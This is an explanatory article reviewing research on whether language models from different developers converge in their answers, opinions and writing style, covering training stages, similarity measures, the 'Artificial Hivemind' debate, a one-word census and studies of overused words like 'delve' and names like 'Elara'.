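# Convergence of style and views in language models across developers and generations

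## What does it mean to say that chatbots converge?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek build these models separately and run chatbots on them. Researchers say that these chatbots converge when they tend to produce similar answers, wording and opinions where many different ones would do equally well. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) told 105 models from more than twenty developers to pick a word, with no restriction on the choice. "Serendipity" made up 46% of the answers (372 of 816), and the next most common answer, "apple", came up 44 times. The models gave 122 different words in all, and 112 of them are more common in ordinary English than "serendipity".

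Researchers disagree about how rival companies' models came to share habits like this one, partly because people use "converge" to mean several different things.

### How an assistant is made

A chatbot acquires its habits in stages of training, and explanations of convergence differ largely over which stage is responsible. Most developers do not publish the details, but the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released the data and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage.

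Training starts with a *base model*, which learns only to predict the next piece of text. Given a question, it may answer or continue with more questions, since both patterns occur in its training text. The larger Olmo 3 model was first trained on about 5.5 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), mostly from web pages, academic papers and code. It was then trained on 100 billion tokens of selected material, including instructions and worked reasoning, to prepare it for later stages of training. So a recent base model has usually been trained on some assistant-like text already, which matters when researchers use base models to show what models are like before they are trained as assistants.

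*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) trains the base model to respond to instructions by imitating example answers, about 2.25 million of them for the reasoning version of Olmo 3. Language models wrote most of these answers. Many came from QwQ-32B, a model by the Chinese company Alibaba, and from DeepSeek R1. The team then filtered out examples that mentioned other developers.

The next stage is *preference optimization*, which trains the model towards answers that people, or models standing in for them, rate higher. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers collect ratings from people, train a *reward model* to predict those ratings, and adjust the chatbot until the reward model predicts high ratings for its answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and uses pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. For the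 reasoning version of Olmo 3, the "better" answer came from a large model in Alibaba's Qwen3 series and the "worse" one from a model about a fiftieth of its size, so no person had to choose between them.

The last stage is *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), where an automatic check scores each answer, for example by testing whether a result matches the reference solution or a program passes its tests. No such check exists for open-ended conversation, so Ettinger and colleagues had a Qwen3 model score each answer between 0 and 1.

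Training one model on another's outputs is called *distillation*. As Olmo 3 shows, it can be used at more than one stage of training, and another developer's model can also act as the judge. Models that share inherited weights, training data or outputs form a *lineage*, which can include models from different companies.

### Four different claims

Someone who says that chatbots converge may mean any of the following.

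- One model gives near-identical answers when people ask it the same question many times (*within-model repetition*).
- Different models give similar answers to the same question (*between-model similarity*).
- The similarity between models grows with each generation.
- The models' answers differ from the *human distribution*, the spread of answers that a population of people gives to the same question.

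Suppose two chatbots each name a cheese eight times. If one always says gouda and the other always says cheddar, each repeats itself but their answers don't overlap. If both say cheddar four times, gouda twice and brie twice, each varies its answers but the two distributions are identical. If shoppers in a survey chose the cheeses in the same proportions, the chatbots would match the human distribution too. None of these comparisons shows whether last year's versions were less alike.

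This happens in practice. In Parikh's data, Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, answers gouda eight times out of eight when asked to name a cheese, while other models usually answer cheddar. The models' answers are less concentrated than people's when the question asks for a country. In a survey of American undergraduates from around 2004, 66% named the United States first. The models named it in two of 820 answers, and the rest were spread over Japan, France, Canada and other countries. Across the census as a whole, different models give strongly similar answers, but this similarity shows no general trend across generations when only models of the same tier are compared.

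A study that samples a single model fifty times can only provide evidence that the model repeats itself. Researchers need a second model to show similarity between models, older models to show a trend over time, and human responses to show that models' responses are distributed differently from people's. Studies most often lack the human comparison.

### The basic measures

*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) reproduces a survey question about federal spending on education from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. Of the respondents, 53.8% called an increase a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority, and 3.9% said it should not be done. The most common answer, here "a top priority", is called the *modal answer*.

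*Entropy* measures how spread out the answers are. In bits, it is *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of each answer. The Pew answers have an entropy of 1.49 bits. Four equally popular answers would have an entropy of 2 bits, and a chatbot that always gave the same answer would have 0.

The *effective number of answers* is the number of equally common answers that would be as varied as the observed pool. It equals 2 to the power *H*, the entropy, which gives 2.8 for the Pew question with its four options. It has to be read alongside the share of the most common answer, because a value near 2 doesn't always mean that two answers are about equally common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) collected chatbots' metaphors for time. Among the 617 responses that settled on a single metaphor, the effective number was 1.86,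 but 85.1% compared time to a river and the rest were scattered across other metaphors.

Both measures need answers that can be counted, but two paragraphs of prose almost never match exactly, so researchers mostly compare longer texts by *embedding similarity*. A separate model turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The cosine of the angle between two vectors gives a similarity score of up to 1. With one widely used embedding model, two answers to unrelated prompts score about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers to the *same* prompt typically score 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. A score of 0.7 may therefore mean only that both texts address the same question. To interpret it, researchers need a *null*, the result they would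 expect if the effect under study were absent.

*KL divergence* measures how far one distribution is from another. For a model's distribution *Q* and a human distribution *P*, it is Σ *Q* log₂(*Q*/*P*). A chatbot that always answered "a top priority" would have a divergence of 0.89 bits from the Pew respondents, and one that reproduced their percentages would have a divergence of 0. The order of the distributions matters, and swapping *P* and *Q* in the first case makes the result infinite because the chatbot gives no probability to answers that 46% of people chose. Developers also use KL divergence to track how far training has moved a model from its starting point, and some penalize it to limit the change.

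### When similarity is a fault

None of these measures show whether variety would have been welcome. A chatbot asked how many divisors 196 has should always answer nine, but one that told every child the same bedtime story would be failing. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2026) sorts tasks into eight categories according to what a user would count as a meaningful difference.

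| Type of task | Example | What can usefully differ |
|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | The largest Spanish-speaking country | Nothing |
| Several correct answers | Any Spanish-speaking country | The answer |
| Random choice | A roll of an imaginary die | The option |
| Problem with one solution | The number of divisors of 196 | The method, but not the result |
| Open problem or design | A comfortable room that uses little energy | The approach to the problem |
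| Encyclopedia question | Why Isaac Newton is famous | Which facts get the emphasis |
| Creative writing | A riddle | Plot, genre, tone and so on |
| Advice or opinion | A Mother's Day gift | The point of view |

Ignoring these distinctions causes problems. When Jain and colleagues raised the randomness of the output, or used general instructions to be diverse, five attempts at a question with a single correct answer produced about two different answers on average. They also asked 22 people to judge whether pairs of responses differed in a meaningful way. Embedding measures matched those judgements fairly well overall, with a rank correlation of roughly 0.8, but the correlation fell to 0.43 on questions with one correct answer. Models used as judges reached 0.9 or more when given the task category. The study is small, covering 105 pairs of responses from one chatbot, and it leaves out mathematics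 because the human judges lacked the training for it. Still, it gives a reason to distrust any single similarity score averaged over mixed tasks.

The taxonomy covers one model's answers. Similarity between models matters most in the last row. Someone who asks a second company's chatbot the same question wants a second opinion, and if the two chatbots are similar enough, the second answer adds very little.

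### Goodhart's law and the rival explanations

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good guide once people make it their target. Schools that drill pupils for an exam raise the marks, but the marks become a worse measure of what the pupils know. In AI, nobody can write down everything people want from a chatbot, so developers train on an imperfect stand-in such as predicted approval. At first, higher scores and better answers go together. *Overoptimization* occurs when training pushes so hard for high scores that it increasingly favours answers that score well because of the stand-in's flaws. Those who fear a catastrophe from advanced AI extend the argument to far more capable systems, which might pursue a slightly wrong goal until little that people value was left. They cite convergence as evidence because it looks like a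 mild case of overoptimization that anyone can measure. People's answers to an open question vary, but a chatbot goes through successive rounds of selection for high scores, each starting from the results of the last (*accumulated optimization*). These rounds concentrate the probability on a few answers, and the variety, which no one was scoring, disappears. If rival companies' chatbots all end up favouring the same answers, that suggests a common pressure.

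Similarity alone cannot establish this, since selecting for correct arithmetic also makes answers alike and does no harm. The similarity could also have at least four other causes: developers may train on much the same data, their raters may have the same preferences, they may copy from each other's models, or the method of measurement may produce some of the similarity. The table shows what we would expect to see if each explanation were the only cause.

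| Explanation | Base models | Training stages | Generations | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulated optimization | Varied, close to the human distribution | Variety falls where training selects for scores | Narrower with each round of selection | Rises at first, then stalls or falls while scores keep rising |
| Shared data | Already favour the same answers | SFT brings the favourites out; later stages add little | Depends on how far the data overlap | No particular link |
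| Shared preferences | Varied | Variety falls at preference optimization | Levels off once models fit the raters' taste | People like the shared answers |
| Copying | Differ, unless model-written text is in their data | Similarity jumps wherever another model's outputs enter | Grows as model-written text spreads | No particular link; favourites pass on whether or not people like them |
| Measurement artefact | As similar as assistants once format and topic match | Scores rise as models learn a common format | Follows changes in length and layout | No link; people answering the same prompt would score as high |

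Each of the rival explanations has some support. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) reports average embedding similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between different developers' models. It suggests shared data pipelines or contamination by model-written text as possible explanations, but concedes that the causes remain unclear. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) argues that the favourites are latent in base models and that SFT reveals and amplifies them. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the similarity is partly an artefact, but even against their stricter null, highly similar pairs turned up two to three times as often as the prompt alone would explain.

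The column on base models seems like the place to start, because accumulated optimization and shared data would lead to opposite results there. It will not settle everything, because a base model already trained on instructions and worked reasoning, as Olmo 3 was, could have picked up its favourites from human writing or from another chatbot's. Comparing training stages is also ambiguous. Olmo 3's preference pairs came from two Qwen models, so if variety fell at that stage, the cause might be selection itself or Qwen's habits, and human taste would have played very little part.

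## Do models from different developers give the same answers?

The rival explanations are worth testing only if different companies' chatbots give the same answers more often than a group of people would. Jiang and colleagues argued that the models do converge, and called the effect an "Artificial Hivemind". Critics have since found serious problems with the paper's measurements. The finding itself has held up better, because other researchers have reached it by simpler methods and compared the models with people.

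### Fifty answers from every model

Jiang and colleagues built Infinity-Chat, a set of 26,070 open-ended prompts, from real user messages in WildChat, a public archive of chatbot conversations. They kept short, harmless English messages sent to OpenAI's GPT-4 models, then used GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, to filter out those with a single best answer. The remaining prompts include a request for a joke about electric vehicles and a question about whether honey is magical.

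Three people checked each of 100 sampled prompts, and a majority judged 89 of the prompts to be open-ended. Estimates of how many reasonable answers a prompt had varied widely, with about 19% below three and 35% above twenty. Across 42 models, answers to the more open prompts were only slightly less similar on average (0.80) than answers to the others (0.84).

In the main experiment, Jiang and colleagues had each model answer a subset of 100 prompts, 50 times per prompt. The models drew words according to their own probabilities, but a cut-off removed the least likely words, so the answers could vary, though not as much as possible. The average similarity between a model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from two different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82.

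DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in China and the United States, used some of the same phrases, and in at least one case two models gave identical responses. Jiang and colleagues also found identical wording when they paraphrased the question.

They also tested how distinctive each model's answers were. For each prompt, they pooled 1,250 answers, 50 from each of 25 models, and picked the 50 most alike. If every model had its own distinctive answer, all 50 would come from a single model. The 50 came from about eight models on average, and from more than ten for some prompts.

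The main example was a request for a metaphor about time. In a plot, the 1,250 responses formed two clusters. Responses in the larger cluster compared time to a river, and those in the smaller one compared it to a weaver.

### One dominant metaphor

Schaeffer and colleagues doubted that there were two clusters and repeated the experiment with 15 more recent models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked for metaphors about time and eleven other topics, including love, silence and the Internet, and collected 50 responses from each model on each topic.

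The original clusters appeared on a plot that reduced embeddings, which are long lists of numbers, to two dimensions. In the new data, two dimensions preserved only 25% to 41% of the variation between responses, so such a plot hides most of the differences. Schaeffer and colleagues then ran three clustering methods on the full embeddings. All three produced more than two clusters for every topic, but the counts ranged from 4 to 52, so the number of clusters seems to depend heavily on the method used.

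Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 read the 750 responses about time and record what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of them, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%. Another 33 comparisons were rarer. The percentages add to more than 100 because 132 responses offered several metaphors.

To check whether the newer models behaved differently from the older ones, Schaeffer and colleagues obtained 2,150 of the original responses, from 43 models, and had them labelled in the same way. The river appeared in 90.2% of these responses, a thief in 4.5%, and weaving in 3.3%.

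The description of two clusters was wrong, but the correction shows, if anything, more agreement. The river accounts for 85.1% of the newer responses that settled on one metaphor, so two of them drawn at random would both use it about 72% of the time. With two equally popular metaphors and no others, two responses would match only half the time. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the responses are concentrated. They think the shape of the distribution matters because the models already produce the rarer metaphors, and a better prompt might bring them out more often.

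Schaeffer and colleagues chose their twelve topics before collecting data. Time also produced the least variety of these topics within individual models, and the third least when they pooled the models, so there is little reason to expect 80% agreement on metaphors in general.

### How similar would any two answers be?

The more serious objection is that the baseline for the similarity scores is too low. Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to unrelated prompts, which might match an advertisement for an invented religion with an explanation of what would happen if the air held twice as much oxygen. Only one in 2,000 of these pairs reaches a similarity of 0.8, but any two writers who kept to the same topic would reach that score more often, however different their ideas were.

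Schaeffer and colleagues proposed a stricter null, made up of pairs of answers to the *same* prompt that express different ideas. They found such pairs in the original responses in two ways. For 15 prompts, Claude Fable 5 read 100 responses to each and sorted them by central idea. For 50 prompts, an algorithm grouped the responses by their embeddings, and the researchers took pairs from different groups. The second method is somewhat circular, because the same embeddings define the groups and supply the scores, but the two methods gave similar results.

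| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | Not given | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (sorted by a language model) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different groups (sorted by embeddings) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, all pairs | Not given | 81% | 61% |

The last row comes from a run in which Jiang and colleagues used a sampling method meant to increase variety. The figures were at least as high at ordinary settings.

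Between a fifth and a third of the pairs with different ideas pass the 0.8 threshold, so passing it is weak evidence that two answers contain the same idea. But pairs in the full set pass it two to three times as often, which is more than the shared prompt can explain.

The excess over the stricter null is good evidence that models often repeat an idea, but it doesn't show that they do so more often than people. That null leaves out every pair that shares an idea, and people share ideas too. If a thousand people wrote metaphors about time, many of them would presumably write about rivers, as writers have since Heraclitus, and their responses would also exceed this null.

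The null may also be too strict, because Schaeffer and colleagues built it from models' responses. If all the models write about a topic in the same way, that raises the null and hides some of the convergence. The researchers found almost no such effect across unrelated prompts, where two answers from the same model scored 0.111 and two from different models scored 0.109, but they could not rule it out within a single topic.

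The count of eight models among the 50 most similar answers has the same problem. If it made no difference which model wrote an answer, 50 answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight is therefore closer to complete separation than to complete mixing. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 human writers with 50 answers each.

Schaeffer and colleagues reproduced one of the central measurements. In their newer models, responses from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, close to the original result. They dispute the interpretation and leave open whether the Hivemind is real. In a revised version of October 2026, Jiang and colleagues describe the two clusters as visual and concede that unrelated prompts are not a matched baseline.

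Neither team has human answers to the same prompts. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some from online workers for three prompts, but gave up on the data because they suspected that language models had written most of it.

### The same tests for models and people

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared models with people on three standard creativity tests. In the Alternative Uses Test, participants list unusual uses for a common object, such as using a book as a doorstop or a fly swatter, an example from Duke University's account of the study for general readers, *LLMs Are Different. LLMs Are the Same*. In Forward Flow, participants start from a word such as "candle" and keep writing down the next word that comes to mind, up to twenty. In the Divergent Association Task, they list ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible.

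These tests suit the purpose because they leave little room for style. A shared way of constructing sentences would make chatbots' short stories look alike even when the plots differ, but it would hardly affect a list of nouns. The tests also control for the effect of the prompt. People who list uses for a fork answer the same prompt as the models, so any similarity it creates should appear in both groups.

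Wenger and Kenett tested 22 models. Many came from the same developers, so for the statistical comparison they kept one model from each of seven developers, including GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 and Meta's Llama 3 70B. They recruited 114 people online and removed 12 who finished suspiciously fast or failed attention checks. They embedded each participant's full response to a prompt and calculated the distance between each pair of participants as 1 minus the cosine similarity, so a higher number means more variety.

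| Test | Average distance between models | Average distance between people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

The effect size is the gap between the averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, and researchers conventionally call 0.8 large. The models' answers were more alike than the people's on every test, partly because the models used many of the same words.

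Individual models were about as original as individual people. They scored slightly higher on Alternative Uses and Divergent Association, and slightly lower on Forward Flow. Someone who judged a chatbot by a single response would have no reason to suspect a problem, because the similarity appears only when several models' answers to the same prompt are compared.

Wenger and Kenett checked several other explanations, using the Alternative Uses Test.

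The first was the length of the answers. With the original instructions, models gave longer descriptions of each use than people did, which could have made their answers look more alike. The researchers rewrote the instructions twice, until the models gave about as many one-word answers as the people. The average distance between models rose only from 0.427 to 0.459. The researchers then kept only the one-word answers, and the distances became 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people. That gap is still large, but it is half the original. The form of the longer answers may therefore explain part of the original gap, though discarding them also discards much of what the participants had to say.

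They also considered whether related models were responsible for the similarity. On the same objects, the average distance was 0.441 among five Llama models, all from Meta, and 0.445 among models from seven developers. With so few models, this comparison could easily miss a small family effect. But if each company's models answered in a distinctive way, the Llama models should have been clearly closer to one another.

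All the models had the same standing instruction to be a helpful assistant, so Wenger and Kenett tried different ones. When they told the models to be as bold and original as possible, and promised $200 for the best score, the distance rose to 0.576, still well below the 0.738 for people. Oddly, it also rose slightly, to 0.492, when they told the models to be bland and soulless.

Finally, the human participants might have cheated by using a chatbot. Wenger and Kenett compared them with people who had taken the same tests in person before chatbots were common. The new participants' responses were slightly more varied on two tests and slightly less varied on the third, so there was no sign that chatbots had made them much less varied.

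The study's main weakness is that it compares only seven models. They form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs are not independent and the very small p-values overstate the certainty. The models are also from GPT-4o's generation, which their developers have long since replaced. Finally, the study measures distances with embeddings, which are an imperfect guide to whether a person would call two answers different.

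According to Duke University, Wenger expected this result because commercial models all learned from the internet and have the same goal. This reasoning combines two of the rival explanations, shared data and shared preferences, which the experiment cannot separate because it included only finished chatbots.

### Counting identical words

Parikh's census compares words directly, without embeddings. It counts two answers as a match only if they are the same word, ignoring differences in capitals, plurals and spelling. Nearly all of the 96 prompts have the form "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Parikh gave each prompt to each of the 105 models up to eight times, always in a new conversation with no other instructions, and collected 78,348 usable answers.

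In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the answers. Examples include the Sahara for deserts (99%), Zeus for gods (96%), oak for trees (95%), hammer for tools (95%) and Toyota for car brands (94%). In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. The models disagreed most about virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up 23%.

To measure how far each model follows the others, Parikh calculates the *surprisal* of its answers, which is high for an answer that the other models rarely give:

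*s*(*a*) = −log₂ [(*n* + 1) / (*N* + *V*)]

Here *n* is the number of times the other models gave the answer *a*, *N* is the total number of answers they gave in that category, and *V* is the number of different answers in the category, including the model's own. Adding 1 to *n* keeps the surprisal finite when no other model gave the answer.

When asked to pick any word, the models answered "serendipity" 372 times and "apple" 44 times out of 816. Suppose that one model gave eight of these answers, seven of them "serendipity" and one "apple". The other models then gave 808 answers, including 365 of "serendipity" and 43 of "apple". With 122 different words in the category, the surprisal of "serendipity" is −log₂ [(365 + 1) / (808 + 122)], or 1.35 bits, and that of "apple" is 4.40 bits. The model's average is 1.73 bits. A word that no other model used would have a surprisal of 9.86 bits.

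A model's overall score is the average over its answers in all categories. Each additional bit means its answers are, on average, half as likely among the other models. The scores run from 1.00 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4, a small model that gave many answers no other model gave.

The developer's country makes almost no difference. Models from the leading American companies average 1.54 bits and those from Chinese companies 1.59. Small open models (2.33) and models that hobbyists or small teams have tuned to play characters (2.50) differ more from the rest. But much of their variety comes from how randomly they sample. When Parikh set the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero, so that a model should always give its most probable answer, several of them became much more like the rest. WizardLM-2, one of the five most unusual models in the main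 census, became the most conventional, because its most probable answers were the common ones.

### Could something simpler explain it?

The census has the advantage that one can see exactly what the models agree on, which makes it easier to test objections.

Models from major developers agree with each other more than the other models do, so the agreement does not seem to come mainly from weak models with a small set of stock answers. Among the 87 models from major developers, "serendipity" makes up 49% of the answers, and a single answer accounts for at least 80% in 31 of the 96 categories. Among the other 18 models, "serendipity" makes up 28%, and 15 categories reach the 80% level. The two groups have the same most common answer in 82 categories.

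Parikh compared the models' answers with a database of word frequencies and found that the favourite was the most frequent of the available words in only 14 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but carrot made up 92% of the vegetable answers and potato only 4 of 828. The favourites averaged 63% of the answers, whereas they would have averaged 12% if models had picked among their answers in proportion to how common the words are. This rules out the crudest version of the shared-data explanation, in which models repeat whatever word occurs most often. Shared data could still have a subtler effect, since a text that names *an example* of a tree may well favour oak even if other tree names are more common overall.

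Requiring a one-word answer could also have forced the models into stock answers. When Parikh dropped this requirement and looked at the first answer in each reply, the share for "oak" went from 94% to 95% and the share for "rose" fell from 93% to 85%. The requirement does affect names, though. When asked for a painter in one word, the models mostly answer "Picasso", but with no limit on length they tend to answer "Vincent van Gogh", which is more than one word.

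Models that don't give the most common answer still tend to agree with each other. When a model names a condiment other than ketchup, it names mustard 91% of the time. When the inventor isn't Edison, it is Tesla 95% of the time, and when the vegetable isn't carrot, it is broccoli 83% of the time. This is evidence against the idea that the shared favourite hides distinct preferences in each company's model.

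Almost all models share the most common answers, but some differences between companies remain in the less common ones. Parikh used the less common answers that models share to find each model's nearest neighbour. For 56 of the 93 models with relatives in the census, the neighbour was a relative. The expected number would be about 43 if models had no particular rare answers in common and differed only in how often and how far they departed from the most common answers.

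The results describe the chatbots as their providers serve them, not the models alone. For 47 of the 105, including all of Anthropic's and OpenAI's more recent ones, requesting a temperature of zero had no visible effect, so outsiders cannot tell how much of their consistency comes from the settings. Turning off reasoning in the 25 models that allow it raised their average surprisal from 1.54 to 2.10 bits, so reasoning apparently makes a model more likely to give a common answer, such as "oak" when asked to name a tree. Claude models helped run the study and edit the text while also being among its subjects, which is a conflict of sorts, but anyone can check the transcripts and code.

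### Models and students

Agreement on the Sahara or Mount Everest is not very surprising, because most people would probably name them too. Parikh therefore used the survey of American undergraduates, which covers 20 of his categories. The students had listed members of each category, and he counted only their first answers.

The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. For trees, 95% of the models' answers were oak, while 31% of the students named it first. The models also rarely gave the answers that come second or third for people. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of the students, but the models named it only 3 times in 828. The two exceptions were occupations, where doctor made up about a third of answers in both groups, and countries, where the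 students mostly named their own.

This comparison mixes agreement between models with each model's repetition of its own answers, because each student answered once and each model up to eight times. To remove the effect of repetition, Parikh gave each model one vote, for its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The gap widened. The top answer took 75% of the models' votes and 34% of the students', and the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. This is the clearest evidence so far that models from different developers agree more than people do.

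The models gave 92% of their votes to answers that at least one student had also given, but they shared the students' favourite in only 5 of the 14 categories. If training had just exaggerated the most popular human answer, the favourites should have matched much more often. Either something else determines the models' favourites, or these students are unrepresentative of the people whose writing and ratings shaped the models.

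The second possibility deserves some weight. The students answered two decades ago and were a narrow group, all of one nationality and mostly the same age. They also listed as many examples as they could, while the models had to pick one, and for six of the 20 categories Parikh had to rerun the prompt with the survey's wording on a smaller set of 44 models. Categories with an obvious example are also overrepresented among the shared ones, so 69% is higher than one would expect for the whole census. These differences are unlikely to explain the whole gap between two answers and nine. A broader group of people would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap.

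## Do they write in the same style?

Parikh's census asked for single words, which are too short to show style. In longer texts, chatbots have recognizable habits, such as "delving" into topics, writing sentences like "It's not X, it's Y", and naming their heroines Elara. Some habits appear in almost every company's models. But software can identify which company's chatbot wrote a text far more often than chance would allow, so the models can't all be writing in the same way.

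### How to identify an overused word

To find words that models overuse, researchers compare each word's rate in models' text with its rate in human text of the same kind. Frequency alone doesn't show overuse, since "the" is frequent in nearly all English text.

*AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) compares how people and models continue a text. The researchers counted words in stretches of 12 tokens over 100,000 English continuations. The verb "emphasize" appeared 16 times in the human versions and 5,180 times in the models' versions. Their published scores match this formula, where *M* is the models' count and *H* is the human count:

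score = ln [(*M* + 0.5) / (*H* + 0.5)]

For "emphasize" this gives ln(5,180.5 / 16.5), or 5.75, so the models used the verb about 314 times as often as people did. Adding 0.5 to each count keeps the score finite for words that people never used, such as "additionally", which the models used 421 times.

Ranking words by ratio favours rare ones. If we rank them by the number of extra uses instead, "and" comes first, with 9,214 more uses in the models' text, although the models used it only 1.3 times as often as people did. "Emphasize" ranks near the top of both lists, so it is both distinctive and common, and a reader will probably notice it. "Importance" also rose, from 68 uses to 2,684, presumably because the models often wrote about emphasizing the importance of something.

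The choice of human text used for comparison matters as much as the formula. For *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) had 67 models write fiction from Reddit prompts and listed the words and phrases each model overused most. "Flickered" was among the top 120 words for 98.5% of the models, "muttered" for 82.1% and "nodded" for 73.1%. But they compared individual words with general English, and by that standard a human novelist would also overuse "muttered" and "nodded". "Containment" and "addendum" are on many of the lists too, which probably has more to do with the prompts than the models.

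Their evidence on phrases is better, because here they compared the models with human fiction from Reddit and with out-of-copyright books. After dropping short function words, they found "voice barely whisper", as in "her voice barely above a whisper", among the 40 most overused three-word phrases for 68.7% of the models. Some models used the "It's not X, it's Y" pattern 6.3 times as often as people.

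Very large ratios can mislead. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, used the name "Elara" 85,513 times as often as people did, but people use the name so rarely that a few more human uses would greatly reduce that ratio.

### Elias and the lighthouse

Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, looked more closely at recurring names. They asked four small models for a story in five slightly different ways, such as "Write a story", and repeated each request 1,000 times per model. The 20,000 stories came to 12.8 million words, and 88.3% of them contained at least one of 11 words, all names, occupations or settings. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%.

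The models used "Elias" 2,428 times per million words, about 900 times as often as 2,700 novels published between 2007 and 2021, where it occurred 2.7 times per million. Among 272,600 stories posted on Reddit by amateur writers, only 50 contained an Elias and 235 a lighthouse.

Hamilton and Mimno write that the 11 words differ little between models, but their figures for each model suggest that this is true of the lighthouse and not of the names.

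| Uses per million words | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4-Mini | Olmo 7B | Published novels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 | 5.5 |
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 | 2.7 |
| Mara | 48 | 0.5 | 10,718 | 85 | 3.9 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 | 0.0 |

All four models mention lighthouses at least 240 times as often as novelists do. But the name Elias appears mainly in Gemini's stories, Mara in GPT's and Elara in Olmo's. Gemini uses "Mara" less often than novelists do. Claude doesn't favour any of these names as strongly, though it titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret". Researchers who pool texts from several models can therefore mistake one developer's habit for a shared one.

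The models did not just reproduce the most common stories in their training data. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in the data for Olmo 3's later training stages. Only 3,053 contained any of the 11 words, and "Elias" occurred 52.7 times per million words, far less often than in Olmo's own stories. In Parikh's comparison with word frequencies, too, the models' favourites were rarely the most common words available. Hamilton and Mimno suspect that training steers models towards "safe" stories, away from adult content and copyrighted characters, but they did not test this.

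### Habits that fade

"Delve" became the best-known sign of chatbot prose because of its sudden rise in scientific writing. According to *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), its rate rose from 0.58 per million words in 2020 to 8.50 in 2024. By then, GPT-4o still overused "delve", but less than GPT-3.5 had. It no longer overused "boasts", but it used "underscore" much more.

*Beyond Via* (2026), a study of academic abstracts, found that more recent models have stopped using "delve" and "intricate". It also found that most of the models it tested strongly favour "furthermore", but GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, does not.

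*How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) examined papers from CHI, a conference on human–computer interaction, and found that the use of "delve" and similar words peaked in 2024 and had fallen back by 2026. Researchers may have started to avoid them once the words became notorious. But the models had changed too, and the study concludes that the peak reflected a single generation of models.

Other changes in the CHI papers did not reverse. Their word choice stayed denser and their vocabulary wider than before chatbots. This fits with research finding that recent models from different companies share a dense style that people find harder to read (cited in Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, *Frontier models need only one text*, 2026). Density is harder to identify than a word like "delve", so developers and writers may have had less reason to correct it.

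Some older habits have also survived. Gemma already used the name "Elara" often in 2025, and Desai and colleagues report that GPT's recent stories and opinion pieces still rely on balanced antitheses, which closely resemble "It's not X, it's Y".

A developer can change some of its models' habits quickly. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) scores responses on various traits, with GPT-4o set at zero. OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat scored 0.69 for use of bold and italics, but GPT-5.1-Chat scored −0.50. Verbosity fell from 0.23 to −0.85 between the same two releases. Anthropic's Claude models were much steadier, and even the 30 traits that changed most shifted by only 0.13 on average.

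### Telling the models apart

A classifier can usually tell which of five leading chatbots wrote a response, so the five do not all write in exactly the same way. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They trained the classifier on 10,000 responses from each chatbot and tested it on responses it had not seen. It identified the right chatbot 97.1% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

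They then removed or altered parts of the texts and trained new classifiers, to find out where the differences were.

| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The original responses | 97.1% |
| The words in random order, without punctuation or formatting | 88.9% |
| Only the formatting, with a marker in place of other text | 73.1% |
| Another model's paraphrase | 91.4% |
| A Chinese translation | 91.8% |
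| A one-paragraph summary | 58.1% |

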